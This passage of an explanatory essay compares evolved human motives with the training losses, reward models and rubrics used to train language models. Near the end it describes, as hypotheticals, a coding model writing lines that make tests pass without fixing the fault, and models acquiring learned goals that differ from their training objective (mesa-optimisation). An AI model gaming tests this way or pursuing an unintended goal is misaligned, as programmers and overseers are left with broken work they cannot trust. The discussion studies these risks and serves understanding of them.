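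Relatedness can also matter in ways that these two cues do not explain. In *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020) asked 196 people about their full, half and step-siblings. Among siblings who had lived together, closer relatives did not have better relationships overall, which is what we would expect if people use living together as a proxy for relatedness. But among siblings who had lived apart, closer relatives got on better. These siblings may have used other cues, such as resemblance, or have been told how they were related.

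The evolutionary premise is also uncertain for animals in general. Wilcox's *Incest Isn't Taboo in Nature* reports an analysis of many experiments, which found that animals seldom avoid mating with relatives. Lieberman and colleagues limit their claim to long-lived species that have few offspring. In these species, each offspring lost to inbreeding is a larger share of a parent's reproduction, so selection for avoidance should be stronger.

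### Inherited ends and learned means

If evolution supplies the motives, general learning might find many of the ways to satisfy them. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, agree with Cosmides and Tooby that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved, because it would have no goals and no way to tell whether it had succeeded. They think motives solve this problem and leave plenty of room for general mechanisms. A motive sets a problem but leaves the solution "massively under-specified". A hungry child can cry for a parent, copy a sister who has found something to eat, discover by accident how to open a jar, or make a plan. Any of these succeeds if it ends the child's hunger.

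Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which the biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens pulled up a length of string with their beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. Grabbing with the beak and gripping with the foot may be innate, but ravens' ancestors never encountered meat on strings, which could have prepared them for the sequence. The birds solved the problem suddenly, without long trial and error. Their desire for the meat gave them a reason to pull the string, and they used some more general ability to work out how.

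Chiappe and MacDonald accept the argument for built-in standards of success but reject the idea that each standard needs its own way of reasoning. They expect specialised mechanisms where a problem and its cues stayed the same for a very long time, as with the three-dimensional layout of space, and general ones where conditions changed too fast. As evidence of such change, they point to a million years in which European forest and cold steppe replaced each other unpredictably. A changing climate would make flexibility useful, but it does not show how much of that flexibility came from general mechanisms.

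Chiappe and MacDonald give broad examples of evolved motives, including safety, love, social status and a sense of accomplishment. Tooby and colleagues are more specific. For food alone, they mention sweet, salty, bitter, sour and savoury tastes, fat, the smell of rot, past illness and the stage of a pregnancy. The two lists are compatible because hunger can be a single motive that responds to many inherited cues, so a short list of motives may leave out a great deal of inherited detail.

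People can also learn new ends. Carruthers describes how children who eat broccoli with sugar or peanut butter come to like it on its own, much as a rat comes to like a light because food follows it. Carruthers also proposes that humans have a general system through which beliefs about a thing's value change how good it feels. People enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive, and clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect it to smell of sweat. After choosing between two things they liked equally, people tend to like the chosen one more. This happens even in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget the choice. Carruthers suggests that people see themselves choose something and infer that it must be better, but says that nobody has tested this explanation.

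If Carruthers is right, a child who hears that a food or a custom is good can come to value it for its own sake, so general learning supplies some goals as well as ways to reach them. Carruthers argues that selection would let hearsay change something as important as what a child values because the benefits of many foods and customs take a long time to appear, so the community's opinion is often a better guide than a first impression.

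This conflicts with Tooby and colleagues' argument that designs which simply adopt other people's values would die out. The conflict disappears if beliefs adjust inherited values without replacing them. A mother's praise might make a bitter vegetable taste a little better, but it would not make her daughter willing to give her brother everything. Carruthers is unsure whether the proposed system supports inborn knowledge or general learning, since it is innate but works across every kind of value. The system also can only adjust feelings that already exist, so it could not have produced the core set of them.

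### Evolving a reward function

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman used a computer simulation to test whether evolution could supply a learner with a useful standard of success. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was, based on what it sensed, and stayed the same throughout its life. The other chose actions and changed with experience. If the rating rose after an action, the creature became more likely to repeat that action in similar situations.

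Ackley and Littman did not specify which situations were good. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and their offspring inherited their networks with some mutations, so evaluations that led to useful learning could spread. Populations that could both evolve and learn tended to survive longer than populations that could do only one.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned the idea into a systematic search in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They took a large set of possible reward functions, gave each one to a learner, and let the learner live out its life in a range of environments. They then measured the fitness it had achieved:

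best reward function = the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness

The learner responds only to the reward, while the search responds only to fitness. Similarly, an animal learns from pleasure and pain, while natural selection depends on how many descendants the animal leaves.

In one environment, a life lasted 20,000 steps and food came in boxes that were always empty for the first 10,000. A learner rewarded only for eating would have had nothing to learn from during that time. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the creatures spent the early steps in what looked something like play and were already good at opening boxes when the food appeared.

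In another environment, fitness depended only on eating, but a creature could not eat while thirsty. Food and water were in different places, and after a drink the creature had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The best reward functions gave more reward when the creature was not thirsty, although drinking by itself added nothing to fitness.

A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose the food is five steps from the water, and a creature that reaches the food eats one meal per step until it becomes thirsty. The chance that it arrives without being thirsty is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it does, it eats 10 meals on average, because thirst has a one in ten chance of stopping it after each meal. An average trip therefore provides 5.9 meals and takes 16.9 steps (one to drink, five to walk to the food, 5.9 to eat and five to walk back), which is about 0.35 meals per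 step.

Now suppose the creature gets a reward of 1 for a meal and nothing for anything else. As with the rat, each estimate moves a tenth of the way towards what the act brings, but this now includes the value of the situation the act leads to. The first meal raises the estimate for eating from 0 to 0.1. On the next successful trip, the last step of the walk leads to a situation worth 0.1, so the estimate for that step rises to 0.01. The value spreads back by one act per trip. Drinking comes six acts before the first meal, so its estimate first rises on the seventh trip, by only 0.1⁷, or one ten-millionth. If the creature also gets a reward of 0.1 for each step on which it isn't thirsty, the first drink raises the estimate for drinking to 0.01.

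The extra reward for being free of thirst has to be the right size. A creature that stays beside the water and keeps drinking collects it at every step. A creature that makes the trips collects it on an average of 10 of every 16.9 steps, and also gets its meals. If the extra reward is 0.1, making the trips earns 0.35 + 0.59 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41 per step, while staying earns 0.1. If it is 2, making the trips earns about 1.5 and staying earns 2, so the creature will learn to stay beside the water and never eat.

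Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis gave a general explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). If a learner had no limits on its experience, memory or planning, no reward could serve it better than fitness itself. A limited learner may do better with a different reward that compensates for its limits. In the example, the creature rewarded only for meals would eventually learn to drink, but it might waste much of its life first.

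This strengthens the case for evolved motives. Cosmides and Tooby argue that people need them because nobody can observe fitness. In this simulation, a reward equal to fitness was not the best one even though the learner could observe every meal. But the result does not support the idea that hunger and thirst need separate mechanisms, because a single learner used one reward function for both. The researchers also decided in advance that the reward could depend on hunger and thirst, whereas brains had to evolve ways to detect such states.

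### What genes can specify

Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) that some things are much harder for genes to build into a motive than others. Genes can specify a taste receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to a reward system. But people learn concepts such as death and family, and genes cannot fix in advance which brain cells will represent them. Genes therefore cannot directly specify a circuit that produces fear whenever a person thinks about a death in the family. Turner concludes that genes specify fairly simple responses, and that more complicated values develop from these through learning.

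Turner's argument gives another reason why people have no inborn desire for as many descendants as possible. An ordinary person could not observe enough to make good use of such a desire. It would also be hard for genes to attach a desire to the concept of a descendant, because children acquire that concept only after years of learning.

Tooby and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. A motive needs only what they call a "minimal sufficient specification", the simplest cue that reliably picks out the right things. A simple cue that distinguishes men from women might be enough to direct a young person's sexual interest at first, and a richer idea of what is attractive could then develop from the people it picks out. A child needs no inherited concept of a sibling if it responds appropriately to a newborn in its mother's care and to the children it lives with.

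This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the child still has to know who its mother is and recognise that she is caring for a baby. Perhaps it treats the person who fed and carried it as its mother, and recognises a baby by its size and cry. Each of these cues is simpler than the concept of a sibling, but someone would have to trace the whole chain to show that genes could specify it. Years spent together predict aversion better than beliefs about who is a biological sibling, which fits Turner's argument well. If genes could attach an aversion directly to the concept of a biological sibling, those beliefs should matter more.

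Another possible answer is that some concepts are not learned in the way Turner assumes. Carruthers reviews experiments in which infants about a year old look longer when members of a group fail to help each other or to behave alike, which suggests that the infants expected them to. He concludes that people have an innate mechanism for identifying social groups. If a concept develops in much the same way in everybody, genes might be able to connect a motive to it. But the infants have had a year of experience with people, so the experiments cannot show how much of the concept they learned.

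A motive can also become attached to a learned concept without any inherited information about that concept. Nausea can make a person dislike chicken, although no gene refers to chicken, because the aversion attaches to whatever the search of memory turns up. Believing that a custom is good may similarly change someone's feelings about it. This is close to Turner's conclusion that learning builds complicated values out of simple ones, so Turner disagrees with Tooby and colleagues mainly about how many simple values there are and how detailed they are.

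### When a proxy stops working

Motives respond to proxies for fitness, so they can mislead an animal when its surroundings change. For most of human history, for example, the sweetest things people could find were ripe fruit and honey, which are good sources of energy. Suppose that unripe fruit, ripe fruit and honey score 2, 6 and 9 for sweetness and provide 2, 6 and 9 units of energy. A forager who always picks the sweetest food will get the most energy. But once a diet drink with a sweetness of 10 is available, the same forager will always choose it and get no energy.

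The body has some protection against this mistake. Carruthers notes that the gut detects carbohydrates and fat, and that its signals affect how much people like the food they have just eaten. People could therefore come to like a drink less if it tastes of sugar but provides none.

A sugary drink is a harder case because it does supply the energy that the tongue and gut detect. Tooth decay, diabetes and heart disease come years later, so each drink counts as a success and further experience strengthens the habit. The learner has no independent standard for judging its own taste. A person can read about diabetes and decide to stop, but only because they also want to stay healthy, and that desire has to compete with the desire for sweetness.

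Harm to health can also have little effect on fitness. A heart attack at 65 may shorten someone's life by twenty years but barely reduce their number of descendants, if at all. Even over many generations, then, selection might do little to weaken a taste for sugar that causes heart attacks at that age.

General learning can make a motive a less reliable proxy for fitness. A forager who could only pick fruit would never taste anything sweeter than nature provided. People learned to grow sugar cane, refine it and put it in drinks, and so became very good at satisfying their taste for sweetness. The better an animal is at finding new ways to satisfy a motive, the more likely it is to find some that didn't exist while the motive was evolving.

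A motive may also fail to respond to a new danger. Tooby and colleagues point out that children in American cities often become afraid of snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely of cars, stoves or stairs, which are far more likely to hurt them.

Other species can exploit a proxy too. Sznycer and colleagues note that many birds treat any chick in their nest as their own, which is usually correct, but cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners to raise the chicks. Some mistakes of this kind do much more harm than others. Two unrelated people who grew up together on a kibbutz each lose one possible partner out of many, but a small bird that raises a cuckoo may lose its whole brood.

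## Whether a training loss is a general criterion of success

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn during pretraining to predict each piece of a huge body of text from what came before. A single score measures their predictions about cookery, contract law, grief and long division. Cosmides and Tooby's argument suggests that a learner with one standard for so many subjects would do badly at most of them.

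### One rule for recipes and love letters

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The pretraining loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A language model receives the first three words, and its loss on the next word depends on the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

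A language model's training loss is calculated the same way for every kind of text. Suppose a recipe contains the words "beat the butter and sugar", and the model gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose also that a love letter contains the words "I miss your laugh", and the model gave "laugh" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. The average loss on the two tokens is 1.84, and it would be the same if their probabilities were swapped. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual tokens a little more probable. Doubling a token's probability always lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, whichever text it comes from.

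Good predictions still differ between the two kinds of text. After "preheat the oven to 180", the next word is almost certainly "degrees", but after "I miss your", many words are plausible. Suppose "laugh" comes next in 30 per cent of letters, and we treat every other word as a single alternative. A model's average loss is then 0.76 if it gives "laugh" a probability of 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.61 at 0.3, which is the lowest possible. A model therefore minimises the same loss by being nearly certain in the recipe and less certain in the letter, much as a bakery profits by emptying its shelves and a car park by filling its spaces.

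### Testing the loss against the argument

The first step of Cosmides and Tooby's argument, that a learner needs a criterion of success, holds for language models. A new model's parameters are random numbers, and nothing in the training text determines that the model should predict it. Engineers chose prediction as the standard, as the forester chose how to count an underestimate of a tree's height. The third step also has a counterpart in language models, since good predictions differ markedly between domains. But this difference doesn't rule out a single criterion that works in all of them.

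The loss works partly because it avoids the obstacles that prevent a person from learning what promotes fitness. Each prediction is scored immediately. The sample is also very large. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a hundred million times the number of choices that the woman in the earlier example makes between the ages of 20 and 60. Unseen alternatives are not a problem either. A rat that presses the left lever learns nothing about the right one, but the next word in a text is the same whatever the model predicts, so that word is enough to calculate how every possible prediction would have scored.

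These advantages come from scoring prediction instead of action. The loss gives a love letter that led to a marriage no more weight than one that its recipient threw away. If a misprint in a recipe calls for two cups of salt, a model that predicted "cups" gets a lower loss than one that predicted "teaspoons", although anyone baking the cake would prefer the second prediction. Most recipes describe edible food because people with evolved motives wrote them, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the food is edible.

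Denying that there is a domain-general criterion of success could mean any of four things. The first is that nothing measures success in every domain, which is false regardless of the training loss, because fitness does. The second is that no individual can measure fitness within a lifetime, and the loss doesn't refute this. The third is that no observable signal could serve in every domain. The loss refutes this claim if success means predicting text, but not if it means fitness. The fourth is that no single learning mechanism could meet the different standards of different domains. The loss refutes this at least for written domains, because one network trained by one procedure can meet the standards of recipes, letters and legal contracts. The network may develop specialised parts as it learns, but nobody has to build them in.

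### From prediction to ability

An evolutionary psychologist could reply that predicting text is only one domain. Whether this objection holds depends on whether a lower loss also makes a model better at other things. It plausibly should, because a model predicting the last line of a long calculation will do best if it can get the calculation right.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defends a strong version of this idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many methods of modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that with logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to store each token. A token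 with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.05 takes about 4.3, so a better predictor can store a text in less space. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that next-token predictors are equivalent to compressors that keep their inputs in order, with almost no difference in error.

The proof connects prediction with compression, but only measurement can show whether either is related to ability. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models' average scores on standard tests with how well they compressed text, and found a nearly linear relationship, both overall and in each of three areas.

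Later data fit less well. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, analysed the 13 models in the series. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave the correct next token therefore grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it. But two indices that combine results from many tests of ability show no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in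 how much they gain from writing out long chains of reasoning, which the loss doesn't measure.

Ability has also risen while the loss stayed still. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

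| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, or training on scored attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage at all. Kaplan works for a rival of OpenAI and was arguing against a proposal to limit AI development by loss, but the losses in the comparison are OpenAI's own. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes from the whole series that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years between GPT-4 and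 GPT-5.2 came from post-training, because the loss barely changed in that time.

A study of 19 models that anyone can download gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the models' scores on the Epoch index from their pretraining loss and release date, which together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. Ivanov also measured the loss separately on code, web pages and other writing, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. This is good evidence that the loss reflects something general about a model's grasp of text, though only part of what the model can do. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinite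 loss, since −ln 0 is infinite, but could still be extremely capable.

### Separate standards in post-training

A newly pretrained model continues text and doesn't necessarily answer questions. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may add more questions about burns, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is supposed to make it answer well, so engineers have to define what counts as a good answer.

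One method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used such comparisons to train a second network, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person would prefer the first answer:

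chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model using several definitions of error. The researchers checked mathematics and programming problems automatically, by comparing the model's final answer with the known one or running its code against a set of tests. They avoided using a learned reward model for these tasks because a model under training can find answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly. They did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which have no answer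 key.

For medicine or prose, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should contain. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes automatic checks for reasoning tasks and a separate rubric for each general question. The company also trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used their output to train a single model. In 2026, Anthropic had thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score the results, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The company had evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, covers a move from "verifiable rewards to messy user utility", meaning from answers a program can check towards whatever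 people find useful.

### A rubric for every question

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, tested how well a list of written criteria can replace an answer key. For each of thousands of questions in medicine and science, a strong language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model then wrote several answers to each question, another language model judged them against the criteria, and training made the smaller model more likely to produce answers like the better ones.

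Take a question about a burn, with invented weights. Cooling the burn under running water is essential and counts 1, saying when to see a doctor is important and counts 0.7, suggesting a clean covering is optional and counts 0.3, and avoiding the mistake of recommending butter counts 0.9. An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the doctor scores

(1 + 0.3 + 0.9) ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.76

An answer scores 0.59 if it makes the first two points but recommends butter and leaves out the covering. Gunjal and colleagues compared this kind of sum with a single overall mark from a judge given the whole rubric. The overall mark generally worked better.

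They compared both with a judge that gave an overall mark without a rubric. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the best rubric method scored up to about 30 per cent higher than this simpler method. The gain was much smaller on a multiple-choice science test, so part of the medical gain may reflect practice at satisfying rubrics, which HealthBench also uses.

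The study also trained models with a fixed rubric that was the same for every question, and they did worse than models trained with criteria specific to each question. Cosmides and Tooby would expect this, because a standard loose enough to fit every answer will miss what makes a particular answer bad, such as advice to put butter on a burn. But the study used the same network and training method with every rubric, so the result supports using separate standards but not separate learners.

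### One number or a list

Every one of these scores ends up as a number that changes the same parameters, so it might seem that developers have put the separate standards back together. Whether they have depends on how the training procedure uses the numbers. DeepSeek and Gunjal's group both used a method that compares each answer only with other answers to the same question:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ group's standard deviation

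Suppose a model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem, two right and two wrong, which score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Four answers to a question about a burn score 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 on a rubric. Their average is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so their advantages are also +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the engineers multiplied every mathematics score by ten, the advantages would stay the same.

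The numbers therefore never have to reflect how much a correct proof is worth compared with sound medical advice. The balance between the two depends largely on how many questions of each kind the engineers include. Dulberg and colleagues' agent needed such a comparison because it could make only one move at a time.

A general criterion should also apply to cases nobody had in mind when adopting it. If the owner of the bakery and the car park buys a flower shop, profit applies to the shop without any new rule. Similarly, the pretraining loss applies to a kind of writing that did not exist when the engineers chose it. By this test, a sum of scores for proofs, programs and medical answers is a weighted list rather than a general criterion, because it can't be used to score a poem until somebody writes a standard for poems.

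Human preference comes closer to a general criterion, since a person can compare two answers on almost any subject. But the reward model then depends on the standards the person applies to each subject, and on whether they can recognise a good answer. Most people comparing two long proofs can tell which is easier to read, but not which is correct.

### Whether one reward is enough

Some AI researchers think a list of standards is unnecessary in principle. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that an agent could acquire all the abilities we associate with intelligence by learning to maximise a single reward in a complicated environment. Their example is a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. To get enough food, the squirrel has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its stores, allow for the seasons and deal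 with other squirrels. Perception, memory, planning and social skill all develop because they help with that one goal.

The squirrel example is a good reply to anyone who infers a separate goal from each ability, but a weaker one to Cosmides and Tooby, who would ask how the squirrel came to dislike hunger and whether hunger alone would make it look after its young. Silver and colleagues also don't promise that an agent will learn quickly. A squirrel that had to discover from hunger alone that it should bury nuts in autumn would probably die in its first winter.

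Four years later, Silver and Sutton put less weight on a fixed reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, and less from people's opinions of those actions. Many measurements of the world could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use or a person's heart rate. An agent helping someone learn Spanish could use exam results, and the person's feedback could correct that choice if the reward led to unhelpful behavior.

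This arrangement has two levels. The person's satisfaction selects a reward, and the agent learns from it, much as fitness selected reward functions in Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulations. The upper level has one general criterion, but the agent learns from different signals in different tasks, which is close to what Cosmides and Tooby think natural selection produced. The upper level works only if the person can tell that the Spanish lessons are going badly.

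In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues replied to the 2021 paper. They accept that maximising reward may explain intelligence, but deny that the reward can always be a single number. They argue that animals have several drives, and that some goals require an agent to keep different kinds of success separate. They also think that an agent with one combined reward is more dangerous, because a large enough gain in one respect can outweigh serious harm in another.

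Adding weighted scores can fail to pick out the most useful answer. In an invented example, three answers to a patient's question are marked out of ten for accuracy and for clarity. Answer A gets 10 and 0, answer B gets 0 and 10, and answer C gets 4 and 4. Only C is useful, because an accurate answer doesn't help a patient who can't understand it, and neither does a clear answer that is wrong. But if accuracy has weight *w* and clarity has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C scores 4. Either A or B always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights makes C the best.

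Multiplying the marks solves the problem, since C then scores 16 and the others score 0. A single number can therefore represent this preference, but only after someone has considered accuracy and clarity separately and decided how to combine them. Vamplew and colleagues give another reason to keep the marks separate. If the questioner is a doctor who cares only about accuracy, an agent that kept both marks can switch to answer A, whereas an agent that learned only the products has only a score of 0 for A.

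The dispute is partly about what counts as part of the learner. Silver and colleagues are right that a learner can work with one number, as the rat does with its pellets, but Vamplew and colleagues are also right that this number may have to come from several standards that can't be combined by simple addition. Cosmides and Tooby's first reason requires only Vamplew and colleagues' point, while their conclusion about separate mechanisms would require Silver and colleagues' point to be false.

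### Progress where answers can be checked

If learning depends on a good standard of success, AI models should improve fastest at tasks where developers can supply one. Several trends fit this prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures at about the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning. On a fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, progress continued at a steady rate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

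WeirdML also shows that checkable answers are not sufficient, because its tasks involve code, which a computer can score. Developers had probably not focused on these tasks. The timing alone also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, notes that over the same few months models also began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power for each answer.

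Differences between companies help a little with this problem. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. A change that affected the whole industry at once would not explain this difference in timing, but each company's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning might. Others attribute the later increase to AI agents that help with programming, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

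Mathematics and programming answers can both be checked automatically, but models don't improve equally in the two fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The companies' priorities, their training data and the length of the tasks may matter as much as whether a program can check the answer.

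The comparison is also hard to measure, because progress is easiest to track on tasks that are easy to mark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for particular tests, which can make scores rise faster than ability. To reduce this problem, Hong et al. gave models some of Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

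In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer ones from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two scored about the same on the index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for training methods that use models as judges.

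The results fit the view that models fall short where good work is hard to define, but Epoch's tasks are also longer than ordinary tests, require several tools, and depend on knowledge of how the institute works. Any of these differences could explain the low marks, even if developers could score this work as well as they score ordinary tests. The test also measures how good models are at one time, not how fast they are improving. If Epoch's October and November marks are comparable, Anthropic's best public model gained 17 points from one version to the next on work that no program could mark.

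## Whether a training loss does the work of evolved motives

A motive prompts behavior as well as scoring its results. Hunger makes a forager look for food, and it also marks a meal as a success. When someone asks a trained chatbot how to treat a burn, it recommends cold water rather than butter, even though no program calculates a loss and no judge scores the answer. The answer comes from the question and the model's parameters. The loss shaped those parameters during training, so its role is closer to that of natural selection, which shaped the forager's hunger, than to that of the hunger itself.

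### Three roles for a score

Fitness, built-in reward and motives all separate better results from worse ones, but they do it at different times and in different places. Fitness determines which designs spread. A built-in reward, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, changes what an animal does next time. A motive gives the animal something to aim at now. A training loss could be like any of them:

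| | What works it out | When | Does the animal or model represent it? | Does it guide action after learning stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitness** | Nothing; some designs leave more copies | Over generations | Not normally | Only through the designs that spread |
| **Built-in reward** | Circuits in the animal's brain | Soon after an act, throughout life | It registers the reward and may predict it | Only through what the animal has learned |
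| **Motive** | The animal's brain | Before and during an act | Yes, well enough to recognise the goal | Yes |
| **Training loss** | A program outside the model | After each prediction or answer in training | Not necessarily | Only through the parameters |

The loss has less in common with a motive than with either a built-in reward or fitness. Like a built-in reward, it scores each attempt soon after it happens. But it is more like fitness in that the model doesn't calculate it.

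The last column matters because companies usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it. Suppose someone froze a rat's estimates at 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, then swapped the levers' pellet supplies. An ordinary rat that tried both levers would, on average, rate the right one higher after about seven presses of each. The frozen rat would keep pressing the left lever for the rest of its life, because its behaviour would reflect only the rewards it received before its estimates were frozen.

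A released model is less rigid than the frozen rat because it can use what it reads. If a user replies that a command failed, the model will usually try a different one. It does this in response to the user's words, without a loss changing its parameters.

### What a released model does without its loss

According to Tooby and colleagues, motives set trade-offs and goals, divide effort, prepare plans and start actions. A released model does most of these things in some form. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a program that fails its tests, and lets the model run commands on a computer.

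The model's goal comes from the programmer's request. Tooby and colleagues point out that an animal can work towards a goal only if it can tell the goal state apart from other states. The model can do this by running the tests and reading the results. The pretraining loss could not supply this goal, because it could be just as low for a record of a failed repair as for a record of a successful one.

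The model also has to choose between repairing the fault and writing a few lines that produce the expected answers only for these tests. Nothing scores the two options while the model works. If graders in training checked only whether the tests passed, both kinds of solution may have earned full marks, and the model may lean towards whichever was easier to find.

The model may put in more or less effort, trying three repairs or thirty before it gives up. A forager's hunger grows the longer she goes without food, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent and does nothing if nobody sends it a message. A company can write a program that starts the model every hour, but then a clock prompts the model to act, as hunger prompts the forager.

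With only its parameters and the conversation, the model can write a plan and then the text of a command, which another program carries out.

Motives also change an animal after it acts, through what Tooby and colleagues list as "guilt, shame, regret, satisfaction". The loss performs this function best, since it adjusts a model based on its results, but only during training. So if a released model has anything that works like a motive, the model must have learned it.

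### Trained for one thing, aiming at another

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the purpose of a system from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for an object that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. On their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. A program that compares possible chess moves is an optimiser, but a program that labels photographs generally isn't, however low its training loss.

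If training produces an optimiser, two searches are involved:

trained model = the parameters whose behaviour scores highest on the training objective

model's behaviour = whatever scores highest on the model's learned goal

The training objective appears only in the first line. Engineers choose it but not the learned goal, which can be anything that led to good behaviour in training. The second line is an idealisation because it assumes the model always finds the best way to reach its goal. Many models may have no learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues compare such models to plants, which follow useful routines without trying to achieve anything.

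In a simple example, an agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things would both score 1 in every maze, so the rewards give no reason to expect one over the other. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent would go to the door and score 1, and the second would go to the chair and score 0.

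More information about rewards doesn't always determine which motive training produces. Suppose a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and the agent gets a reward when the lamp lights. Someone who saw when the rewards arrived could work out that they were for the light. But an agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will press equally often and earn the same rewards. Training can favour one over the other only if they behave differently.

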